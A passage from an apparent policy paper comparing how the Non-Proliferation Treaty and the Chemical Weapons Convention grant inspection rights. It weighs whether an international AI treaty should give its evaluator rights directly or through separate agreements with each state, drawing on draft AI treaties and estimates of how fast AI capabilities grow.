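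The history also cannot show what a stricter rule would have done. If the NPT had required a safeguards agreement to be in force before a state could join, North Korea could not have joined in 1985 and then run its new reactor for more than six years without comprehensive inspections. It might have accepted inspectors sooner to get the Soviet power stations. It might equally have stayed outside the treaty, with no obligation to admit inspectors to the new reactor.

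## Treaties that give inspectors their rights directly

A country that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) does not need a separate inspection agreement before inspectors can enter, so it cannot withhold one as North Korea did. The convention bans chemical weapons, requires states to destroy any they have and opens much of the civilian chemical industry to inspection. It opened for signature in January 1993, entered into force on 29 April 1997 and had 193 parties at the end of 2024.

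The convention also created its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and every party is a member. Because the CWC's drafters were designing the inspectorate themselves, they could put its powers and its duty to protect confidential information in the convention itself. The NPT's drafters would have needed the IAEA's separate consent to give the agency rights or duties.

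### Rights that start with the treaty

The OPCW's official text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* has 24 articles and three annexes, and Article XVII makes the annexes part of the treaty. Under Article VI, each party "shall grant to the inspectors access to facilities as required in the Verification Annex". Article IV requires access to chemical weapons immediately after the state has declared them. A government that ratifies the convention also accepts the Verification Annex, which is about a hundred pages long and covers much of what the NPT left to later agreements.

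Inspectors have a right to "unimpeded access" to a site and choose what to inspect there. They can read records, interview staff in the presence of government representatives, and have samples and photographs taken for them. They can analyse samples on site or send them to outside laboratories that the OPCW has designated. As under IAEA safeguards, they may not operate the plant themselves. The annex gives them diplomatic immunities and requires the state to issue them visas valid for at least two years.

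The OPCW circulates a list of inspectors, and anyone a state does not reject in writing within 30 days may inspect there. The state can still object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days and cannot remove someone from an inspection that the OPCW has already announced.

Article IX also lets any party demand a *challenge inspection* anywhere in another party's territory, at declared or undeclared sites. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival in the country. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, and it must do so within 12 hours. The host may protect secrets unrelated to the convention and may dispute the boundary of the site, but it must bring the team there within 36 hours of its arrival in the country. If the host and the team still disagree 72 hours later, the host's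 boundary applies, but it must enclose the whole area named in the request. The IAEA's special inspections, by contrast, need the state's agreement.

### What facility agreements add

The CWC has further agreements, called *facility agreements*, but each covers a single site. The agreement is between the state and the OPCW, and it sets out detailed procedures for inspecting that site. The OPCW's staff negotiate it from a model text, and the Executive Council approves it. Whether a site needs one depends largely on which of three lists, or schedules, its chemicals are on. Schedule 1 contains chemicals such as sarin that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, may have large-scale industrial uses.

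| Site | Facility agreement | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons stores and former weapons factories | Required | 180 days after the treaty binds the state or the site is first declared |
| Schedule 1 facilities | Required | 180 days after the treaty binds the state; for new facilities, before they start work |
| Schedule 2 plants subject to inspection | Required unless the state and the OPCW agree it is unnecessary | 90 days after the first inspection |
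| Schedule 3 and other chemical plants | Only if the state asks for one | None |

Plants that destroy chemical weapons have their own deadlines, and the Executive Council can approve transitional arrangements for some of them.

Inspections can go ahead without a facility agreement. The sites in the last row normally have none. If a Schedule 2 plant has no agreement and inspectors ask to see other parts of the site, the annex gives them "managed access", which lets the state shield sensitive items.

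The annex does not expressly say that inspections of weapons sites and Schedule 1 facilities continue if the facility agreement is late. But inspectors must first visit these sites promptly after the state declares them, partly to work on the agreement. A government would have a weak case for making later visits wait. It could point to the rule that inspectors must exercise their right of access in accordance with facility agreements, but the articles require access without making it conditional on an agreement, and a state that was late would be benefiting from its own breach.

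The drafters also included, in one case, the kind of automatic fallback that the Euratom states had kept out of the NPT. A state may convert a former chemical weapons factory to civilian use under a verification plan agreed with the Executive Council. If the state and the Council cannot agree on a plan, the OPCW verifies the conversion anyway, using on-site inspectors and monitoring instruments.

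Suppose a state with a small Schedule 1 facility deposits its accession to the CWC on 1 January 2027. The treaty binds it from 31 January, and its declaration is due by 2 March. Inspectors can then come on 72 hours' notice, even though the facility agreement is not due until 30 July. If the state joined the NPT on the same day and started talks at once, its safeguards agreement would not be due until 1 July 2028.

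### Late declarations and early inspections

Governments were nearly as late under the CWC as under the NPT. Only 31 of 87 states had sent their initial declarations by the first deadline, 29 May 1997, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). At the end of that year, 32 of the 105 parties had still not done so, and many of the declarations received were incomplete. The OPCW's Director-General called the situation "technical non-compliance".

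The OPCW's *Status of Initial Declarations and Notifications* (1998) lists 34 of the 118 parties as having sent no declaration by 2 November 1998, although Burundi's was not due until the next day. That is 29 percent, about the same as the share of the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states that had no safeguards agreement in 2000. But the CWC had been in force for only eighteen months, and the NPT for thirty years. Equatorial Guinea and Guinea were late under both treaties. Cameroon and Iran had not sent declarations either, although both were members of the Executive Council, which was urging other states to send theirs.

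The OPCW selects sites for routine inspection from those that states have declared, so if a declaration is missing, inspectors may have every right they need and still not know where to go. A challenge inspection can reach an undeclared site, but only if another government requests it. Still, a state can complete its declaration without negotiating terms with anyone, so it has less to bargain over than a state that owes a safeguards agreement.

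Powerful states were also late with their declarations. In the 1998 list, the United States had declared its weapons and Schedule 1 facilities but had not made the general declaration on its chemical industry. Congress did not pass the law implementing the convention until that October. Some other members began declaring their industrial activities only from 2002, according to the Arms Control Association.

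Facility agreements also fell behind schedule. The first were due on 26 October 1997, but by the end of the year the Executive Council had approved only two, both for Schedule 1 facilities, and five transitional arrangements for destruction plants. It had approved none for the 33 weapons stores that four states had declared. Yet the OPCW completed 125 inspections in 22 countries that year. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reported that it was on course for about 250 more in 1998.

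These inspections are strong evidence that a missing facility agreement does not keep inspectors out. They are weaker evidence about what happens when an agreement stays overdue for years, because many of the 1997 inspections were first visits. Inspectors also spent 61 percent of their time that year monitoring American destruction plants, which were apparently the ones with transitional arrangements.

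The record has improved since then. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 229 inspections and only one party that had never sent an initial declaration. Of the 102 parties that submitted annual declarations on past activities, 76 did so on time. Declarations still contain many errors. After 108 of the year's 200 industry inspections, the OPCW recommended that the state add information to its declarations, and three inspections were at plants that turned out not to be subject to inspection.

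Syria shows that giving inspectors direct rights can achieve little against a determined government. Between 2014 and 2024 it amended its initial declaration 20 times, adding a weapons factory, four research facilities and work on six chemical warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised about its declarations were still unresolved. Throughout that year, Syria refused to admit the OPCW team trying to identify who had used chemical weapons there. Even so, no party requested a challenge inspection anywhere in 2024.

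Wasil (2024) writes in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the OPCW, like the IAEA, depends largely on governments and the UN Security Council for enforcement. The CWC's parties suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but tougher measures failed in the Security Council, where Syria had Russia's support. Wasil also writes that the OPCW can remove a member, but Article VIII of the convention rules this out.

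### The INF Treaty and the 2017 prohibition treaty

Treaties between two states can also grant inspection rights without a second agreement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Its inspection protocol was part of the treaty, so each side could inspect the other once the treaty was in force. The treaty set a yearly quota of short-notice inspections and let each side watch the gates of a missile factory in the other country.

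For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Uppsala University, June 2026). Because the treaty had only two parties, negotiators could name particular sites in it and adapt the procedures to them. That would be much harder with nearly 200 parties.

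The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since January 2021, relies on separate agreements with the IAEA instead of giving inspectors their rights directly. Its drafters chose this even though they had twenty years of experience with the CWC to draw on. A party without nuclear weapons that lacks a comprehensive safeguards agreement must bring one into force within eighteen months. This period starts on the day the treaty binds the state, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. The NPT counts the eighteen months from the start of talks, so the newer treaty removes the doubt about when the deadline falls for a state that never opens them.

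The prohibition treaty is also stricter about the Additional Protocol. Any non-nuclear-armed party that had one in force on 22 January 2021 must keep it or accept something at least as strong. A country that gives up nuclear weapons needs an agreement that also lets the IAEA check for undeclared material. If it joins before it has dismantled its weapons, it can wait until dismantling is complete to start talks on this agreement. The treaty specifies no safeguards before then, but the plan for eliminating the weapons can include some.

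The drafters probably kept the IAEA agreements because nearly every country without nuclear weapons already had one, and new inspection rights would have duplicated those agreements. Their choice is therefore poor evidence about what a treaty should do when no inspection system exists yet.

### What the Uppsala figures can show

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They distinguish three models of inspector:

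- *party-on-party*, in which states inspect each other, as under the INF Treaty;
- *agreement-established*, in which the treaty creates a new inspecting organisation, such as the OPCW;
- *delegated*, in which the treaty uses the inspectors of an existing organisation, such as the IAEA.

The party-on-party model accounts for 95% of the bilateral cases. Institutional inspectors, who work for a new or existing organisation, appear in 47.4% of the multilateral cases but only 4.9% of the bilateral ones. If the percentages cover all 99 mechanisms, 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms use the party-on-party model and 18 of the 38 multilateral ones use institutional inspectors.

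According to the study, the difference arises because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and because states cannot as easily dismiss a neutral organisation's findings as political. This explanation is sensible, but institutional inspectors account for slightly less than half of the multilateral cases.

The figures cannot show whether inspectors should get their rights from the treaty or from a second agreement. The institutional category combines new and existing organisations, so the OPCW and the IAEA are counted together. Separate figures for new and existing organisations would not answer the question either, because a treaty could create a new inspectorate and still require an agreement with each state, or it could give rights directly to an existing inspectorate. The figures also count mechanisms, which gives more weight to treaties that have many of them, and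 do not measure whether the inspections worked.

### The two designs compared

| | Separate agreements, as under the NPT | Rights in the treaty, as under the CWC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of access | When the state's own agreement enters into force, due eighteen months after talks begin | Once the state has declared its sites, due 30 days after the treaty binds it |
| Fit to each state | States can negotiate special terms, alone or as a group | Common rules, with details in facility agreements |
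| Ease of revision | Each state must consent to changes in its agreement | Technical changes to the annexes can bind all parties at once |
| Equal treatment | Only non-nuclear-weapon states must accept inspection | All parties have the same basic duties |
| Effect of withdrawal | The comprehensive agreement ends with membership | Inspection rights end with membership |

Direct rights give inspectors faster access to a state once it joins, but they do not necessarily shorten the time between signature and the first inspections. The NPT's first safeguards agreement entered into force just over three and a half years after the treaty opened for signature. The CWC itself took more than four years after opening for signature to enter into force. Its negotiators also had to settle the inspection terms before anyone signed, while the NPT's negotiators left them to the 82 later meetings in Vienna.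 A dispute like the one over Euratom could have prevented agreement on a single treaty that included inspection terms.

The CWC adapts to different countries mainly through general rules. For Schedule 3 and other chemical plants, for example, the maximum number of inspections a country can receive in a year is

3 + 0.05 × N, up to a limit of 20,

where N is the number of such plants it has declared. A country with 100 plants can receive eight inspections, and one with 340 or more can receive twenty. The OPCW can also accommodate some individual requests. One state that declared chemical weapons asked for secrecy, so the OPCW calls it only "a State Party" in its reports. But a group like Euratom, with its own inspectors and its own legal powers, would have been harder to fit into common rules without a special clause in the treaty.

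The CWC is easier to revise, but only for technical changes. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, the Executive Council then has 90 days to make a recommendation, and governments have another 90 to object. If none objects, the change normally takes effect 180 days after the parties are notified, or about fourteen months after the proposal. If a government objects, the conference of all parties can still adopt the change by a two-thirds majority. The parties used this procedure to add new nerve agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020.

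This procedure excludes the rules on challenge inspections, and a single negative vote can defeat an amendment to the articles. Separate agreements let willing states accept stronger inspections without waiting for the rest, as with the Additional Protocol. The drawback is that 45 of the 182 non-nuclear-weapon states with comprehensive agreements still had no Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024, 27 years after the IAEA approved the model protocol.

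The CWC treats its parties more equally than the NPT does, but this does not follow from its legal form. A single text could exempt the strongest states, and the NPT could have required every party to conclude the same agreement. Separate agreements make special terms easier to obtain, but a powerful state can try to make exceptions for itself even when a treaty gives inspectors their rights directly. The CWC's articles do not allow reservations, yet the American law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

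Withdrawal has much the same effect under both designs. A party can leave the NPT or the CWC on about three months' notice, and the inspectors' rights then end. In the NPT's case, they end because comprehensive safeguards agreements last only as long as membership, though their drafters could have chosen a different duration. A state that leaves the NPT may still have older item-specific agreements that come back into effect, whereas the CWC has no earlier inspection agreements.

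## Does an AI treaty need a second agreement?

International law does not require an AI treaty to have a second agreement. Its drafters could give an international evaluator its rights in the treaty itself, as the CWC does for the OPCW. The arguments for separate agreements are practical. Governments might accept inspection more readily, or inspections might work better, if each state settled its own terms with the evaluator. These arguments are mostly weaker for AI than they were for nuclear material in 1968, but the argument that separate agreements would help persuade reluctant states to join is still credible.

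### What exists in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty gives an international body the right to inspect AI systems or the data centres that run them. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in 2024, leaves oversight to authorities in each member country. Many other initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

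The main American commitments are voluntary too. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed that each will form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

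*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the US vice president used the signing to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the US government is nevertheless considering whether to give the accord legal force. That would make the commitments binding under American law, but it would not by itself let foreign or international inspectors into American data centres.

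The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is international but no more binding. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States and China did not. The Next Web reported that month, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines.

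Two broader proposals followed in the same month. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that includes independent checks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* from the Prime Minister's Office. If governments keep to Guterres's timetable, they will have to settle the legal form of any inspections during 2027.

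### What the draft treaties provide

Private researchers have written draft AI treaties. The best known accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI much more capable than humans would cause human extinction. The draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would ban the development of such AI and create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce the ban.

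The draft sets its limits in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires states to report in advance any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any chip cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (together about $500,000 in 2025) must be in a facility the state has declared to the agency.

The agency gets its rights directly from the treaty, so it needs no further agreement with each state. Parties accept continuous on-site verification of how the chips in declared clusters are used. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, they must gather their clusters into declared facilities and send the agency a register of them. If a majority of the agency's 15-member Executive Council approves a challenge inspection, the state has 24 hours to grant access to the suspected site.

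This looks like a decision in favour of a single-instrument treaty, but the commentary makes that less clear. It notes that each country worked out the details of NPT inspections with the IAEA, and that a real AI treaty would plausibly leave out such details too. The draft includes numbers to make the text more concrete. The writers also say they are not well versed in international law. Their draft shows what direct rights could look like, but is weak evidence that anyone has weighed them against separate agreements.

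The draft also has gaps that would affect inspections. The inspected state must approve the inspectors, and the agency is to keep lists of approved names, but the draft does not say what happens if a state approves nobody. It also has no article on ratification or entry into force, so it does not establish when the 120 days begin. On a literal reading, a state that joined a year later would already have missed the deadline.

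Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) revised this text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. They kept the remark about the NPT, the 120 days and the 24 hours, but put an Executive Council in charge. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, and it can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, so each country could veto an inspection on its own territory. For the states with the most to inspect, the 24-hour rule would apply only when they had agreed to the inspection, much as the IAEA's special inspections depend on the state's agreement.

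The United States and China would instead rely heavily on watching each other. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in any member country would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agreement's technical staff would also pass everything they learned to both governments.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty. Developers who use more than a certain amount of training compute would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. According to the paper's summary, the treaty itself would mandate the audits, but the summary does not specify whether each state would also need an agreement with the network.

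Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) makes the proposal closest to the nuclear arrangement, with an inspecting agency separate from the treaty. An International AI Agency would grow out of the existing safety institutes in five phases, and would try out inspections of data centres only in the last. A Secure Chips Agreement would then stop members from exporting large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards. Belfield's chapter on the agency suggests that states could eventually let its auditors into data centres, but does not specify whether the right of entry would come from a treaty or from an agreement with each state.

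| Proposal | Who inspects | Source of the inspectors' rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | A new agency | The treaty, with details in annexes |
| Scher and colleagues | Member states, mainly the US and China, with a joint technical body | The agreement, with methods that vary by facility |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A network of national institutes | Audits that the treaty mandates; any further agreement unspecified in the summary |
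| Belfield | A new agency, separate from the chip treaty | Unspecified in the chapter on the agency |

None of the four makes an explicit case for a second agreement with each state. A government that wanted one could build its argument on five premises:

- An evaluator needs a state's consent.
- States differ in what they host.
- Technical terms change too fast for treaty amendments.
- Secrecy, immunity and liability need individual terms.
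- States will join sooner if the details come later.

### Consent

An evaluator would normally need a state's consent to inspect data centres, just as the IAEA does to inspect reactors. But a state can give that consent by ratifying a treaty that sets out what inspectors may do, as the parties to the CWC have done.

A supporter of separate agreements could reply that an existing organisation or a private auditor would not be a party to the treaty, so it would have to accept its duties separately. This is a difficulty, but the evaluator could cover every member state with a single written acceptance instead of nearly 200 negotiations.

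The need for consent does justify a second agreement with places that cannot join the treaty. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a trilateral agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and they suggest a similar arrangement for AI. If inspectors had no access to Taiwan's chip factories, an AI treaty would have a serious gap, however strong their rights were elsewhere.

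### What each country hosts

A handful of companies train the most capable models, and Belfield expects international rules to focus on five to ten of them. Belfield also notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three firms, concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Most other countries have no such company, though some have large data centres. Norland, with one medium-sized data centre, would need much less inspection than a country with a leading developer.

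A common threshold can take care of most of this variation. In the two draft treaties, a state with no cluster above the limit of sixteen H100s has almost nothing to register. The limit follows from a simple calculation. The time a cluster needs for a training run is

T = C / (N × s × u),

where C is the size of the run in FLOP, N the number of chips, s the speed of each chip and u the share of that speed the operators achieve. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so sixteen of them at half their full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster of this size could train a small model but would be a very slow way to break the ban.

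States also differ in the kinds of clusters they have. Some clusters belong to armed forces or intelligence services, which will not want foreign inspectors inside. Scher and colleagues would let verification vary with a facility's sensitivity, so a military data centre might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits. They concede that states might see this as unfair. Because these variations apply to particular buildings, something like the CWC's facility agreements could handle them without delaying inspections elsewhere in the country.

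A group of states with its own regulator is a harder case. The European Union has an AI law and an AI Office, which already takes part in the network of safety institutes. The EU could reasonably ask an international evaluator to rely on the AI Office's work, as Euratom's members asked the IAEA to rely on Euratom's. A treaty could let the EU join and include a clause for it, but if other governments rejected that clause, a separate agreement might be the only way to include the EU's members.

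### Terms that go out of date

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years, well below the banned level. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers therefore want officials to revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. A treaty amendment that many parliaments must ratify could not be made that quickly.

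A treaty can let its own institutions change technical terms without an amendment. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, the agency's director-general can change a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council decides by majority vote if its members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues keep the thirty days but let either the United States or China veto the change afterwards. Both procedures are much faster than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which takes about fourteen months.

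Separate agreements are slower to update than any of these, as the IAEA found when it tried to replace the original small quantities protocol. An AI evaluator with 150 separate agreements would have to ask 150 governments to accept a new threshold, and some would use the request to reopen other terms.

The best reply is that governments may refuse to let an international official change their obligations at short notice. For example, a legislature that approves a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP may object when an agency later lowers it to 10²³. This is a good reason to restrict which terms the agency can change, or by how much, but it doesn't justify separate agreements. The need to revise terms counts against those, because they would require the same power of revision and every state would have to grant it individually.

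### Secrets, immunity and liability

A model's weights are far easier to steal than enriched uranium. Someone who copies them has the model itself, and the owner may never notice. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, so none could reliably stop criminal groups or dishonest employees. An evaluator that kept copies of several companies' weights would be a more attractive target than any single company.

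Companies have stopped inspection schemes to protect secrets less important than those of AI developers. Belfield notes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. A government with a leading AI developer will want to know exactly what inspectors may see, whether inspectors are immune from prosecution if they break its laws, and who pays if secrets leak.

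The answers could still be the same for every country. INFCIRC/153 contains standard clauses on secrecy and immunity, and the CWC has common rules on both. The draft AI treaties also use general rules. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to remove data or storage devices from a training site and would require a log of all access to training data. In both drafts, governments gain access to models from other countries only if the owner allows it. Companies that operate in several countries might prefer uniform terms, since they would otherwise have to prepare for different rules in each.

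Liability is less settled. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* has no clause on compensation for a leak or on inspectors' immunities. An international agency probably could not afford to compensate a large AI company for stolen weights, so governments would have to decide whether to share the cost or leave it with the company. This question is difficult, but it is the same for every host country, and the answer can go in the treaty.

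The argument for individual terms is strongest when the inspectors come from a rival government. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, a South Korean company would have to show its training code to American and Chinese officials. South Korea might well ask for protections that it would not need if the inspectors came from a neutral agency. A neutral agency could do the inspections instead, but the United States and China may trust only their own inspectors.

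### Joining first and settling the details later

The last premise is the strongest. The NPT supports it, because leaving inspection terms to later agreements helped reluctant states such as West Germany accept Article III.

Supporters of an AI treaty also disagree about how much training compute should trigger regulation. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the highest 10,000 times the lowest. Governments with companies to protect would probably be further apart. If they had to settle the threshold and the inspectors' powers before anyone could sign, the talks might fail.

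Critics can reply that joining has limited value if the inspection agreement does not follow, and many NPT members went decades without one. Until inspections began, an AI treaty would give a government little reason to trust a rival it already doubted. Satellites can find a very large data centre and give some idea of its power use, but they cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

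Early membership would still have some value. A ban on large training runs would bind a state as soon as the treaty took effect for it, so a secret run would be a breach and not just an unfriendly act. Export rules could also take effect at once. Belfield argues that AI chips are suited to export controls because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, so countries cannot rely on a stockpile.

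Article III of the NPT requires safeguards only on the material or equipment supplied, although Belfield writes that the treaty restricts exports to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. The Secure Chips Agreement would be stricter than the NPT, since a country that failed to meet the agency's standards could not import large numbers of the best chips. That would put strong pressure on a country like Norland, but much less on the United States, which designs most of the chips, or China, which is building its own supply chain.

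Postponing the terms may therefore bring in some states that would otherwise stay out, but nobody could check them in the meantime. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends mainly on how long this period lasts and which states are in it. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that avoids the tradeoff, in which the United States and China test ways of verifying chip use before the full agreement takes effect. They present it as hypothetical, and it requires the two countries to cooperate for years without a treaty.

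### No existing agency, and nobody to exempt

The NPT's drafters could rely on the IAEA, which already existed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* points out that AI has no such body, so the treaty must create one. This makes it easier to grant the agency rights directly, because the treaty that creates it can also give it its powers and bind it to its duties.

A new agency also has drawbacks. It would have to compete with the companies it inspects to hire people who understand AI training, and it would need secure places to work. If the treaty gave the agency 120 days before the first registers arrived, it might have inspection rights well before it had enough inspectors to use them. Belfield's gradual approach would avoid this problem by building the agency first. But an agency with its own charter and members might not fit a later treaty, and the drafters of that treaty could face the same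 legal questions as the NPT's drafters did.

The other difference is that an AI treaty could not copy the NPT's exemption for the five nuclear-weapon states. The United States and China are home to most of the leading developers, so a treaty that exempted them would send inspectors mainly to countries that do not build the systems causing concern. Other countries would also object, as Japan and Euratom's members did in 1967, that inspection burdened their companies and spared the American ones.

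The United States and China would each have more leverage than any Euratom member had, because a treaty on the most capable AI would achieve little without inspecting both. The NPT, by contrast, could have entered into force without West Germany. If the United States and China each negotiated a separate agreement with the evaluator, either could hold out for weak terms, and other governments would then demand the same. With a single text, the two would still bargain hard, but they would have to do so before the treaty bound anyone else, and the other parties could see the terms before accepting them.

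A single text does not guarantee equal treatment either. The plan by Scher and colleagues gives two states a privilege, a veto, in the agreement itself. They defend it as a reflection of where power lies, and they may be right that neither country would sign without it. Belfield is more pessimistic and thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, because of the two powers' general hostility, their dispute over chip exports and fears of espionage. Such an agency could have excellent inspection rights and still be unable to visit some of the world's leading developers.

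### What eighteen months could cost

An AI treaty that copied the NPT's deadline would allow each state eighteen months from the start of talks to bring its agreement into force. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, provides one way to judge how long that is. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. On 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, a delay of m months multiplies the time horizon by

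2^(m / 3.6).

Five doublings occur in eighteen months, a 32-fold increase. The next table applies the formula to four delays, using a starting value of 27 hours, which METR reports for the best public models on its newer and harder tasks.

| Delay | Where the period comes from | Growth | Time horizon at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 days | Registering chips under the two draft treaties | × 2.1 | About 58 hours |
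| 14 months | A technical change under the CWC | × 15 | About 400 hours |
| 18 months | The NPT's limit, from the start of talks | × 32 | About 860 hours |
| 24 months | The NPT's limit for original parties, including the time to start talks | × 100 | About 2,700 hours |

At forty hours a week, 27 hours is less than a week's work and 860 hours is about five months'. If an evaluator negotiated its tests with a state at the start of the eighteen months, those tests could be far too easy for the models it found on arrival.

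The result depends heavily on the growth rate. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025, so growth to 27 hours over the following twenty months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, or a factor of about 19 over eighteen months. The tasks changed in between, so the comparison is rough. At a doubling every seven months, the pace METR reported in early 2025, the factor would be about 6. The formula is not useful for much longer delays. North Korea's agreement was almost five years late, and a delay of that length would give an implausible factor of tens of thousands.

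Even if the factor of 32 is correct, it does not mean 32 times as much danger. METR's tasks mostly involve software and do not directly measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or would deceive the people running it. A model that succeeds half the time may also be too unreliable for some harmful uses. On the other hand, the 27-hour figure is for public models, and an evaluator would also want to test unreleased ones.

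The calculation also assumes that development continues while the state negotiates. It probably would under a treaty that only required testing. Under the two drafts that ban large training runs, a state that obeyed the ban would stop training larger models as soon as the treaty bound it, and the time horizon of its models should grow much more slowly. The delay would then mainly help a state that was cheating, because nobody could yet check whether it was complying.

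Delay would also make cheating easier to hide. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, it will fall by a factor of 3^1.5, or about 5, in eighteen months. Three H100s could then do what sixteen can do today, so for the same assurance inspectors would have to find clusters one fifth the size. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than a hundred chips to be hard to find. They propose banning research into more efficient training, partly to stop this trend, but inspectors would have to enforce that ban too. Nuclear inspectors have an easier problem because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall threefold each year.

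## How a second agreement for AI could be designed

An AI treaty could, like the NPT, leave inspection to a separate agreement between each state and an international evaluator. The evaluator would need legal authority to sign these agreements, and their terms would have to suit software as well as buildings. The drafters would also want better protection against delay than Article III provides.

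### Who can sign for the evaluator

Norland's foreign minister can sign for Norland, but the evaluator also needs the legal capacity to make agreements with states. Under Article 6 of the 1986 Vienna Convention, an organisation's capacity depends on its own rules, which include its charter, formal decisions and established practice. The convention covers only intergovernmental organisations. A private group such as METR could sign a contract with Norland, but the contract would normally fall under some country's domestic law. If that were Norland's law, Norland's parliament could change it.

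One existing candidate is the network of AI safety institutes, which Scholefield and colleagues would put in charge of audits. Government institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, 2025). Its members include the United States but not China.

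The network almost certainly lacks the capacity to sign. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) calls it a "forum" whose founders "plan" to share research and work towards common testing practices. The statement provides no charter, secretariat or power to make agreements. Established practice could in principle make up for that, but so far the network has only done joint research and given advice. Its first best practice document, completed in July 2026, advises outside evaluators on tasks such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

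The members could give the network a charter by treaty, or each of the ten members could sign its own agreements. With 150 states in the AI treaty, the second option would mean more than 1,400 agreements and no common board to judge compliance. It would be simpler for the AI treaty to create an agency and expressly empower it to conclude agreements.

A new agency needs time before it can negotiate. The CWC's signatories dealt with this by setting up a preparatory commission in 1993, four years before the convention entered into force. Without a similar commission, some of the time before each state's deadline would pass before the agency had any negotiators.

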